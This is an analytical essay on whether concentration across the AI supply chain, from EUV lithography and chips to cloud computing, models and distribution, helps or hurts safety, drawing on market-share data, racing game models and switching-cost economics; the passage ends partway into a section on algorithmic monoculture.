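# Does concentration in the AI supply chain help or hurt safety?

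## The layers of the AI supply chain and who dominates them

The AI supply chain is the series of industries that turn raw silicon into AI products. Factories make chips using specialized machines that print patterns onto silicon. Other firms design the chips, fill data centers with them and rent out the computing power. AI developers use that power to train and run models, which reach users through chatbots, search engines and office software. Several of these layers are highly concentrated, meaning that a few firms hold most of the market. Economists usually worry about concentration because it can raise prices and lower quality. They have a further reason to care about it in AI, because many experts think more capable AI systems could cause serious harm through malfunction or misuse.

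Some argue that a few large suppliers are easier to oversee, face less pressure to race and can more easily agree on precautions. Others argue that customers and governments who cannot leave a supplier lose their leverage over it, and that a single failure then affects everyone.

There are serious arguments both that concentration helps safety and that it hurts, and some people make both. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, a study of the economics of AI models, Korinek and Vipra (2024) warned that policies meant to increase competition could conflict directly with safety regulation, partly because close rivals have a reason to skimp on safety research. They also valued competition policy as a check on any one firm gaining too much power. In September 2026 the EU's top antitrust official argued that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition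 Mitigates Risk*.

"Safety" covers several things, and concentration can improve some while worsening others. Precaution is what a developer does before any harm occurs, such as testing a model or delaying its release. The fear is a race to the bottom, in which rivals each cut precautions because the others might. Oversight is the ability of governments and independent outsiders to inspect, test and correct a developer. It goes together with accountability, which means that a supplier faces consequences such as lost customers, penalties or liability when it behaves unsafely. A powerful firm can weaken both through regulatory capture, by gaining influence over the rules or the regulator. Resilience is the ability of users to keep working, or recover quickly, when a supplier fails. The main threat to it is correlated failure, in which many users or systems fail at once from a shared cause.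 A careful monopolist might do well on precaution and terribly on resilience, so the two have to be assessed separately.

### From lithography machines to distribution

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light of very short wavelength to print the finest patterns on a chip. Its best-known customer is Taiwan's TSMC, a foundry, which makes chips that other firms design. TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to the 2026 AI Index from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2026). This concentration also makes chip export controls practical, because a government that can regulate a few firms can restrict sales of most of the world's advanced chips.

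Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips. Stanford HAI found that Nvidia's products made up over 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest and Huawei a small but growing share. Nvidia had 90 percent of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip it sells, in 2023, according to *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. Nvidia's position did not collapse between 2023 and 2025. The 2025 figure is a share of all AI computing capacity, which includes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, while the GPU market excludes them.

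The three largest cloud providers, which rent out computing power from their data centers, held 74 percent of the world cloud market in 2023, according to the OECD. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Chinese companies own just over 5 percent. Epoch's estimates do not capture every owner, and they convert different chips into a common unit based on their specifications. Epoch also found that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading model developers, get almost all their computing power from the large cloud firms, so much of the competition between models takes place on infrastructure that the competitors do not own.

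Google is unusual because it is strong at nearly every layer. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, it holds about a quarter of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022, and around three quarters of that comes from chips it designed. It also sells cloud services, trains leading models and uses them in its search engine and email.

The model layer has two tiers. The first consists of frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest capability of the day. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, a law review essay by Goldstein and Salib (2026), lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind "and maybe xAI" at the leading edge. The second tier is larger and includes DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and Meta, which have released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

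Distribution is the last layer, and its firms are often the same ones found in earlier layers. OpenAI's ChatGPT had over 900 million users in early 2026, according to a figure Goldstein and Salib cite. Google and Microsoft had less need to recruit new users because they could add AI to Gmail and Microsoft Office. The OECD lists default settings, exclusive distribution deals and bundling among the main competition risks at this layer. Bundling also makes market shares hard to measure, since a customer who pays for an office suite did not necessarily choose the AI model inside it.

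### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A market with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent has an HHI of 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. The index ranges from near 0 for a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. US antitrust agencies class a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

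Squaring gives large firms so much weight that even incomplete market shares can establish a minimum score. ASML's monopoly in EUV machines scores the full 10,000. Nvidia's 60 percent of computing capacity contributes 3,600 points, however the other firms split the rest. Three cloud providers with a combined 74 percent contribute at least 1,825, the total if their shares are equal. Five owners with a combined 71 percent of AI chips could contribute as little as about 1,000, so ownership of AI hardware could score below the American threshold even though five firms own most of it.

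Schrepel and Auer (2026), in *Special Issue*, point out that an index can decide whether a merger gets a closer look, but that digital products change every few months, so this year's share may reveal little about next year's. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Assessing Antitrust Market Power for Digital Products*, goes further. Customers of digital services can often leave easily or practice multi-homing, the use of two or more suppliers of the same service at once, and Hovenkamp cites the quick rise of DeepSeek and of xAI's Grok as evidence that dominant positions are vulnerable. This objection has force for models but much less for chips, where the OECD finds high fixed costs, long development times and high costs of changing supplier.

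For models, a more basic problem is that there is no agreed measure of market share. *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models* (Thomas, 2026) examines four candidates: revenue, volume of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), downloads and web traffic. Comparable data for the whole market are hard to get because developers and customers deploy models in so many ways.

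Each measure favors a different kind of supplier. Revenue favors expensive models and omits open-weight models that companies run on their own servers. Download counts exist only for open-weight models and don't measure how much each copy is used. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) combined downloads with other indicators and found that Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025, but this finding doesn't cover Anthropic's or OpenAI's closed models. Web traffic counts people who visit a chatbot's site but not software that calls a model directly.

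Public token counts are less neutral than they look because they come from particular platforms. Tunguz (2026) reports in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* that open-weight models had 69.1 percent of the token volume for named models in mid-2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. AIMultiple, an industry analyst, notes that these statistics exclude requests that large customers send through OpenRouter using their own accounts with a model developer.

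The same customers over the same period can make up a highly concentrated market when measured by spending and a fairly open one when measured by volume. Datasaur, an AI vendor, reports that Anthropic took 65.1 percent of spending on 30 percent of the volume, while open-weight models took nearly 9 percent of spending for a quarter of the tokens. Anthropic was therefore earning about six times as much per token as the open-weight models. Its share alone would put the HHI above 4,200 when measured by spending, but contributes only 900 when measured by volume. These figures come from a vendor's blog, so they illustrate the gap between the measures but are weak evidence about the whole market.

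Thomas concludes that where market shares are unreliable, authorities have to analyze the effects of competition directly. For safety, the right measure probably depends on the question. Revenue matters for accountability because a developer could lose it when customers leave. Token volume is a better guide to resilience because it tracks how much work stops when a model fails.

### Will the model layer stay concentrated?

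Part of this debate depends on the idea of a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, the condition is that C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂) for any division of the output between two firms. Natural monopolies tend to arise when fixed costs are high and costs per unit are low. Goldstein and Salib give the example of a factory that could make all the ping pong balls the world wants. A second factory would be wasteful, and if someone built it anyway, competition would push the price down to the cost of making each ball, so neither owner could recover the cost of building their factory.

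The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI models have this structure. In Goldstein and Salib's restatement of the argument, training a model is expensive but answering a question is cheap, so the average cost of an answer keeps falling as a firm gains users. Those users also generate data, which improves the model and attracts more users. Narechania and Sitaraman want governments to consider intervening early, for example by regulating prices or funding a public competitor, because an entrenched monopolist would fight regulation harder.

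Korinek and Vipra share the worry but qualify it. When they wrote in September 2024, competition was fierce, and 14 companies had surpassed the original GPT-4, which had been well ahead of its rivals a year earlier. They compared this to the early years of digital platforms, when many entrants lost money until a shake-out left one or a few. Spending on computing power for frontier models had been growing about threefold a year, which reduces the number of developers that a market of a given size can support. The market is growing too, and they did not claim to know which would grow faster. They thought network effects were much weaker for chatbots than for social media. Their more distinctive concern was a feedback loop in research, in which a developer uses the best model to build the next one faster and its lead might widen until nobody can catch up.

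Goldstein and Salib base their reply on fast followers, developers who match the frontier some months later at a fraction of the cost. Their main example is V3, which DeepSeek trained in 2024 for just over $5 million. It outperformed GPT-4, the best model of 2023, which had cost OpenAI over $100 million. They acknowledge that the $5 million excludes the research that made such cheap training possible. They add that user data matters less than it did, because developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems with checkable answers. They also argue that a training run of perhaps $1 billion is less of a barrier given the size of the market, in which OpenAI alone had revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025.

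Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that training costs halve every eight months. At that rate, matching a given model costs about 40 percent less after six months and 65 percent less after a year. Matching a billion-dollar model six months later would still cost some $600 million. The rest of the saving has to come from settling for a slightly weaker model, which is far less expensive on their other premise, that capability rises only slowly with computing power. If that relationship stopped holding, or if customers came to need the very best model for most tasks, following the leading developers would become much harder.

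The two camps are also partly discussing different markets. The cost of matching last year's best model is falling, while the cost of building this year's best has been rising about threefold a year, so entry can get easier just behind the frontier even as it gets harder at the frontier. For ordinary customers, the evidence favors Goldstein and Salib. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Over three years, the number of developers offering the best available performance at some price rose from 2 to 8, and a quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80 percent from January 2024 to April 2026. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, also points to falling prices and changes of leader. Yet the OECD still describes the market as highly oligopolistic and expects the structural risks to intensify. The frontier matters most for precaution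 and oversight because new dangerous capabilities are likely to appear there first, and only three or four firms operate there.

Goldstein and Salib say open-weight models trail the frontier by about six months. By September 2026 the gap had narrowed to 4 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used composite of benchmark tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 61, and Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 57. NeuronFeed, summarizing a report by Mozilla, calls this the smallest gap yet recorded. Index points do not convert neatly into months, so six months is best treated as a rough figure.

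The pressure on the leaders also depends on whether followers are allowed to release their models. Korinek and Vipra expect that open release would stop being feasible once models pose serious safety risks. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so a government that restricted them on security grounds would remove some of the competition that Goldstein and Salib's argument depends on. Rules meant to improve safety could therefore increase concentration, regardless of how training costs change.

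None of this changes the assessment of chips and cloud computing much. Goldstein and Salib leave those markets aside and agree that they look substantially more concentrated than the market for models. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four futures that differ in how interchangeable models become and how much money it takes to build one. In all four, there is a risk of excessive concentration somewhere in the chain, and the providers of chips and computing power come out ahead.

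### Nvidia, Hugging Face and the cost of leaving

A firm that dominates one layer can also expand into another. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website from which developers download open-weight models, for $12.93 billion. The price consists of roughly $11.9 billion for the company and up to $1 billion to retain its staff, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*. The companies expect to close the deal in the first half of 2027 if regulators allow it.

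Anyone who downloads a model needs hardware to run it, usually Nvidia's. Before the companies announced the deal, Fortune (2026) explained that a healthy supply of open models keeps customers on Nvidia's chips while OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Anthropic develop their own. So the open-weight models that reduce concentration at the model layer may increase it at the chip layer.

*AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase could close off an important distribution channel or tie its developers to Nvidia's hardware and CUDA, the proprietary software that runs on it. European regulators are examining Nvidia's pledge to keep Hugging Face open and neutral between chip makers. Ten civil society organizations have asked for a full investigation, arguing that Europe could trade dependence on foreign models for dependence on one company's chips.

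It is less clear whether the EU can review the deal at all, and a market with few firms is easier to oversee only if regulators have that authority. Hugging Face has annual revenue of only about $150 million, and EU merger rules normally apply when at least two of the firms each have more than €250 million in turnover within the EU. Nvidia has already challenged the EU's review of its earlier purchase of the Israeli startup Run:ai on similar grounds, and Bologa expected the European Court of Justice to rule in December 2026. The Justice Department is separately examining whether Nvidia structured a licensing deal with the chip designer Groq to avoid review, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*.

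Regulators' fears about the Hugging Face deal mostly concern switching costs, which are the money, time, data or performance a customer loses by changing supplier. Lock-in occurs when these costs keep a customer with a supplier it would otherwise leave. Nvidia could create lock-in without banning rival chips from Hugging Face. If popular models ran first or fastest on CUDA, developers who moved to other chips would lose time and performance.

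Portability and interoperability are often proposed as remedies for concentration. Portability lets customers take their data, number or settings to another supplier, as when someone changes phone company and keeps the same number. Interoperability lets rival products work together, as when someone calls a friend on another network.

Lock-in can also arise at the model layer, where a business connects a model to its other software, fine-tunes it (trains it further on the business's own data) and designs working routines around it. Fideres, an economic consultancy, argues that as these investments accumulate, a rival has to be dramatically better to justify switching. *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, from the think tank cep, predicts that AI agents, which carry out tasks across a customer's systems, will raise switching costs further. But Fideres also says AI could weaken lock-in.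 If models become good enough at converting connections, workflows and fine-tuned settings from one supplier's system to another's, customers could automate most of the move.

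## Formal models of rivalry and precaution

Economists and philosophers have modeled the feared race to the bottom as mathematical games in which each developer chooses how careful to be while its rivals do the same. These games contain no data about real companies, but they are useful for checking whether the usual premises imply that having fewer developers would make them more cautious, and which premises that conclusion needs.

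### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ. It then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s. Only the team with the highest score builds its AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is that team's safety level.

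A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ measures how much skill counts relative to recklessness, since dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score. At µ = 0.5, a team with no precautions beats any fully cautious team, however capable. At µ = 6, skill decides most races.

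The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The reduction also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). If µ/(en) exceeds 1, teams choose complete safety and the risk is zero.

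With µ = 1 and maximum enmity, the risk is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams but only lowers it to 60 percent for five. Adding teams raises the risk because a team with many rivals will probably lose, so it rarely bears the risk that its own haste adds.

Knowing more about teams' capabilities can increase the risk. With two teams, µ = 2 and maximum enmity, the risk is zero when nobody knows any capabilities, 33 percent when each team knows only its own, and 42 percent when everyone knows everyone's. In the last case, the leader can be only as cautious as its lead over the runner-up allows, so it takes almost no precautions in a close race. When enmity and µ are both low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, but complete ignorance is never worse than either.

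Adding teams can also lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. At an enmity of 0.5, the formulas give a risk of 19 percent for two teams and 44 percent for five when µ = 2, but 2.1 percent for two teams and 0.5 percent for five when µ = 6. In this version of the game, only weak teams cut precautions, and the strongest team always wins. Each team is less careful when there are five than when there are two, but five teams are much less likely to all be weak. At this level of enmity, five teams become safer than two only once µ passes about 3.8, when the risk is already down to around 5 percent.

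### How much danger each extra firm adds

A simpler contest model separates each firm's haste from that of the whole industry. Suppose n identical firms spend money on speed, each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, and the prize is worth 100. A firm that spends x out of a total X expects a profit of 100x/X − x, so it raises its spending until 100(X − x)/X² = 1. When all firms spend the same amount, each spends 100(n − 1)/n².

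| Number of firms | Spending per firm | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 |

The second firm adds the most danger, because the first must now compete for a prize it was certain to win. Whether further firms add danger depends on whose haste causes accidents. If only the winner's haste matters, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, danger peaks at two firms and falls slightly with each additional one. If every firm's haste matters, danger keeps rising, but by less with each new firm. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) contains a related result for two rival states: the more the loser's precautions affect safety, the more dangerous the race.

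Total spending is probably the better guide for AI today, because several developers run models of similar capability at the same time and any of them could have an accident. By that measure, ordinary changes in concentration have little effect. A merger that reduced the number of frontier firms from four to three would cut total spending from 75 to 66.7. Most of the safety benefit comes only with a complete monopoly, which also raises the greatest worries about power and lock-in.

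### Recent models of the AI race

Two models from 2026 support the view that more developers mean more danger, for different reasons. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed. Past a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

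*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Reaching the second stage earlier brings the payoff forward and improves the lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but it also raises the chance of a catastrophe that destroys every lab's business.

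A lab in this model accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the accumulated hazard by at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three labs, this threshold is 8.3 percent a month. A common rule that sets one research share for every lab to maximize their joint payoff lowers the threshold to 0.25 percent, because no lab can win the prize by hurrying and the labs jointly count the whole hazard, while a lab acting alone counts only a third of it.

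The probability of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. Under the common rule it is 6 percent. A single lab would have the same threshold as the common rule, since the formula reduces to r when N = 1, so here too most of the increase in risk comes from adding the second lab.

The levels deserve little weight because they depend on chosen inputs. Gan took the 75 percent figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that three labs put half their computing power into research. With a starting figure of 25 percent instead, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

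The effect of adding labs is more robust, but it also depends on an assumption. In the main version, an extra lab changes the industry's total hazard only if it makes the labs go faster. If each lab instead adds a fixed hazard of its own, the pressure from the contest peaks at three labs, and each lab may slow down when a fourth enters. Total risk still rises with the number of labs in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs. In the simple contest, too, each lab's haste can fall while total haste rises.

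UChicago Harris reports that in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if one firm credibly commits to slowing down, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model, if one of three labs almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of computing power, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. This reduction is only about a quarter of what the same restraint achieves when it binds all three labs.

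### When rivals can see each other

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of rivals' capabilities is usually safer than private knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues had earlier concluded that such information is dangerous, but that result now looks like a product of their assumptions. In their game, the highest score wins for certain, so a tiny lead is worth a lot. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck, so that a weaker side sometimes wins. In this version, rivals who learn they are far apart compete less, while rivals who learn they are close cut safety drastically. The first effect dominates unless small leads nearly decide the race.

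Teams in the 2013 model choose their precautions once and cannot react to each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that keep advancing until they stop for good, with a risk of disaster for as long as either continues. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, they never go past a certain ceiling, because a firm at that point knows that if it stops, its rival will notice and then prefer to stop too. If firms learn of a stop slowly enough, there are equilibria in which both race forever and disaster is certain.

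Even with perfect visibility, the two firms never stop earlier than a monopolist would. How much further they go depends on how the market rewards being ahead. In one example, where better technology cuts costs and firms compete on quantity, the monopolist stops at a technology level of 0.51 and rivals may go as far as 0.59. In another, where each firm's market share depends on its lead, the monopolist stops at about 1.9 and rivals may go as far as 3.5 under one set of plotted values. Monopoly therefore adds much more caution in the second market than in the first.

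In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the firms can also slow down, pause and restart, while safety knowledge improves at its own pace. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge. The firms race if the hazard is low, and the leader waits for safety knowledge to catch up if it is high. At intermediate levels, either pattern can sustain itself, so two identical industries could behave differently depending on what each firm expects of the other. Restraint is harder to sustain when rivals see a firm's internal capabilities only after a delay, because a firm that speeds up can build a bigger lead before anyone responds.

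These results weaken the case for concentration as a route to coordination, since separate firms can sometimes restrain themselves if they can see what the others are doing. The ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* also extends to more than two firms. Ten developers are surely harder to watch than two, so having few developers may still help. The kind of information also matters, because published capability scores can make rivals hurry by showing how close the race is, while proof that a developer has paused gives them a reason to pause too.

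### Monopoly profits and strict standards

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) gives reasons to doubt that a monopolist would be the most cautious developer, as in the models above. It accepts the concern that rivals rush and are hard to monitor, but points out that monopoly profits can pay for larger models and that a dominant firm can corner scarce chips and talent. Concentration could therefore speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. It also gives firms more money and more reason to lobby, which makes safety rules harder to enforce. Korinek and Vipra's 2024 paper on AI market structure, a revision of this one, discusses only the danger from competition in its passage on safety.

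The model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues partly supports the argument about profits. Giving each firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner. The effect on the risk of disaster depends on the same critical market size that determines whether racing is worthwhile. When there are few firms, extra resources can make development safer, because each firm can spend on both speed and precaution. So rich monopolists may well move faster, as Vipra and Korinek feared, without being more dangerous. None of these models covers lobbying.

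Vipra and Korinek recommended combining a contestable market, meaning one that newcomers can realistically enter, with high safety standards like those for public utilities. The models suggest that contestability can weaken precaution. In the simple contest, a monopolist doesn't rush only because nobody else can take the prize, so the possibility of a rival entering would give it a reason to hurry. Contestability may still be worth having as a check on power, but precaution would then depend mostly on the safety standards.

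How well standards work depends on what they control. In the game of Armstrong and colleagues, if a regulator could hold every team to a safety level of at least 0.9, the risk could not exceed 10 percent, however many teams raced. Precautions would take the same number of points from every team, so no team would fall behind by complying. Gan examined a rule on effort that raises the share of computing power each lab uses for safety from 5 to 25 percent. The three labs respond by raising the share they use for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk falls only from 75 to 54 percent. If a common rule also covers research, the risk falls to 4 percent with the same share used for safety.

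A standard for results would therefore be much stronger than a standard for effort, but it requires a regulator who can tell how safe a frontier model is before an accident happens. If the regulator can't, it may have to limit the speed of development directly. The two parts of the remedy, strict standards and a contestable market, can also conflict. Vipra and Korinek note that much of the cost of complying with rules is fixed, so large firms bear it more easily, and strict standards could shut out the newcomers that a contestable market needs.

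The government could also enter the race. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a public project that put safety ahead of speed could lead private developers to behave more cautiously, according to UChicago Harris. That would lower the risk while adding a competitor, so competitors' motives matter as well as their number.

### Missing customers and regulators

All these models assume that precaution slows development or reduces progress. Armstrong and colleagues subtract it from a team's score, and in Gan's model, safety research uses chips that could otherwise make AI systems more capable. This assumption is a fair description of delaying a release for more tests, but a poor one of work that makes an AI system follow instructions reliably, which customers want anyway. Rivalry could well increase that sort of precaution, but a model that treats all safety work alike cannot represent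 this effect.

The assumption that developers respond to their rivals has some experimental support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices on their opponent's last move and on who was ahead, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. This suggests that a market with one clear leader could still contain reckless followers. But the participants were individuals in a stylized game, without the boards, lawyers and reputations that AI companies have.

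The models also cover almost nothing in the supply chain beyond the number of developers, although chips and cloud computing are more concentrated than AI development. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) partly fill this gap in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* by calculating how the price of computing power changes the split between safety and performance. A dominant chipmaker or cloud provider could influence that price, so concentration further up the chain might affect precaution even if the number of developers stayed the same.

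Regulators and courts are also mostly absent from these games. In most of them, a careless developer loses only what its rivals lose too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows that a loss that falls equally on everyone cancels out when a player compares moving first with letting a rival do so. Legal liability would not cancel out in the same way, because it falls on the developer that caused the harm.

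The biggest omission in Gan's model is the influence of customers. They receive whatever computing power is left over, and what they pay does not affect the labs' decisions. With four or five labs, capability research takes 95 percent of computing power and safety takes the other 5 percent, leaving none for customers. Real developers need revenue to pay for their chips. If customers left a supplier after an accident, or paid more for a model they trusted, unsafe behavior would cost that supplier revenue, and competition could reward caution. This works only if customers can tell which supplier is safer and can leave the one that isn't.

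## Formal models of lock-in and shared failure

Since the 1980s, economists have studied markets in which leaving a supplier is expensive. They have focused mostly on prices, but their standard model can be applied to safety with a few changes. Other models describe what happens when many users depend on one system, whether or not they could leave it.

### Bargains, then rip-offs

Klemperer (1987), in *The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs*, modeled two firms that sell to the same customers in two periods. Customers choose freely in the first period but pay a cost to switch suppliers in the second. In the simplest version, the firms sell identical products and cannot commit in advance to a second-period price.

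Suppose two firms can each supply a year of service for $1 million, and switching between them costs a customer $300,000. In the second year the rival can't profitably charge less than $1 million, so the current supplier can charge up to $1.3 million before the customer leaves. Both firms want that extra $300,000, so in the first year they bid the price down to $700,000. The customer pays $2 million over the two years, the same as if switching were free.

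In their survey *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer (2007) call the pattern "bargain-then-ripoff" and consider the simplest version misleading. Firms may spend their expected profits on marketing instead of discounts, and they may focus on their own customers and leave their rivals' customers alone. Early competition for customers can also be weak, because buyers know that a firm with a large market share will charge more later, so a low price today attracts them less. *Procrastination Markets* (2021) models another reason, which is that customers who expect to shop around later don't insist on the best offer at the start.

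Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs are more likely to raise prices than to lower them, and they cautiously favor policies that make rival products compatible. The conclusion rests mostly on theory. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer 2005) found little convincing field evidence on whether switching costs raise profits, though the few laboratory experiments suggested that they do.

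### From price to safety

A supplier can exploit locked-in customers by lowering quality as well as by raising prices. Suppose it cuts back on testing and the resulting errors and security breaches would cost a customer $200,000 over the time it expects to use the service. If switching costs $300,000, the customer stays. If better conversion tools reduced the switching cost to $100,000, the customer would leave, and the supplier would have to weigh its savings on testing against the loss of the customer.

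However, lock-in doesn't automatically make cutting safety profitable. The supplier can impose up to $300,000 of extra cost before the customer leaves, and a safety cut uses up $200,000 of that. If the cut saves the supplier only $50,000, it gains $150,000 by cutting safety and raising the price by $100,000, but $300,000 by keeping the tests and raising the price by the full $300,000. It will therefore skimp on safety mainly where it can't raise the price instead, or where customers notice a higher bill but not a higher risk. Both seem likely for AI, since it is easier to write a price into a contract than a model's safety.

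Early discounts are also poor compensation for bad safety. A later price rise moves money from the customer to the supplier, and competition can force the supplier to return that money in advance through discounts. But cutting the safety tests costs the customer $200,000 and earns the supplier only $50,000. Even if competition forces the supplier to return all $50,000, the customer is still $150,000 worse off.

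New customers give locked-in ones some protection because developers often sell the same model to both. Suppose testing costs $4 million, and skipping it would drive away 100 prospective customers worth $50,000 each. The supplier keeps testing because it would otherwise lose $5 million. Once the market matures and only 20 prospective customers remain, it would lose only $1 million, so it stops. Klemperer describes a similar "fat-cat" effect in prices, where firms with many existing customers charge more because they have less to gain from winning new ones. By the same logic, large established suppliers would be the most tempted to cut back on safety. The fat-cat effect makes entry easier for newcomers that seek only new customers, but switching costs make it harder for any entrant that needs to take customers from its rivals.

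Lock-in also protects careful suppliers. If a developer's three-month delay to test a model costs a customer $200,000, but switching to another developer would cost $300,000, the customer stays. Lock-in could therefore relieve some of the pressure to race, but only after customers have chosen a supplier. While a market is young, lock-in makes each new customer more valuable, which gives developers more reason to hurry.

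### Leaving and complaining

In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to declining quality, exit (leaving) and voice (complaining or otherwise pressing for change). Exit costs the supplier revenue but may not reveal what went wrong. A complaint can describe the fault, which is especially useful when the developer's own tests missed an unusual error.

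*Exit, Tweets, and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2021) models voice as an informal bargain in which customers stay as long as the firm responds to their complaints. Miller (2016), discussing an early draft in *Exits, Tweets and Loyalty*, explains that this bargain is easier to sustain when the firm has more market power. For example, a supplier that expects to earn another $100,000 from a customer will spend $60,000 on a fix to keep it. In a fiercely competitive market, the supplier might expect only $40,000 and let the customer go.

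Gans and colleagues tested the idea on 4 million tweets to or about US airlines. Complaints rose when flights ran late, and rose more for airlines that operated a large share of the flights in a market. The 2017 version of the study also found that airlines were more likely to reply in those markets. These results are evidence that concentration can strengthen voice, but replying to a tweet takes much less effort than fixing an AI model.

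The bargain also needs a believable threat to leave. A supplier can ignore a customer's complaint about a $200,000 loss if it knows that switching would cost the customer $300,000. In Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, the reward for voice is a share of what both sides gain by avoiding exit, so complaining achieves little when nobody would leave anyway.

Schoppa argues in *Taking Voice Seriously* that people can have power even when leaving is hard. People with limited ways out have more reason to act together, so hospitals stuck with the same AI supplier might jointly demand better testing or lobby for regulation. If only some customers left, the campaign could weaken if those who cared most about safety went first. Suppliers can therefore be held accountable despite lock-in, but only if customers can organize or appeal to someone with power over the supplier.

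### People with nothing to switch

Many of the people AI could harm are not customers of the developer responsible. For example, the victims of a cyberattack may have no contract to cancel with the company whose AI model the attackers used.

Easier switching can make outsiders less safe. Suppose a safeguard costs each customer $10,000 in delays and refused requests but spares outsiders $500,000 in expected harm. If switching were free, customers who cared only about their own costs would move to a rival without the safeguard. A switching cost of $300,000 would let the developer keep it. Easier switching therefore pushes developers to provide only the kinds of safety that buyers care about, such as reliability and the security of their own data. Protecting everyone else requires liability, regulation or a developer willing to bear the cost.

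### When a better tool makes everyone worse off

Monoculture, a term borrowed from farming, means that many users rely on the same system. Its best-known danger is a shared shock, as when one disease destroys a crop that every farmer has planted. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even without a shock.

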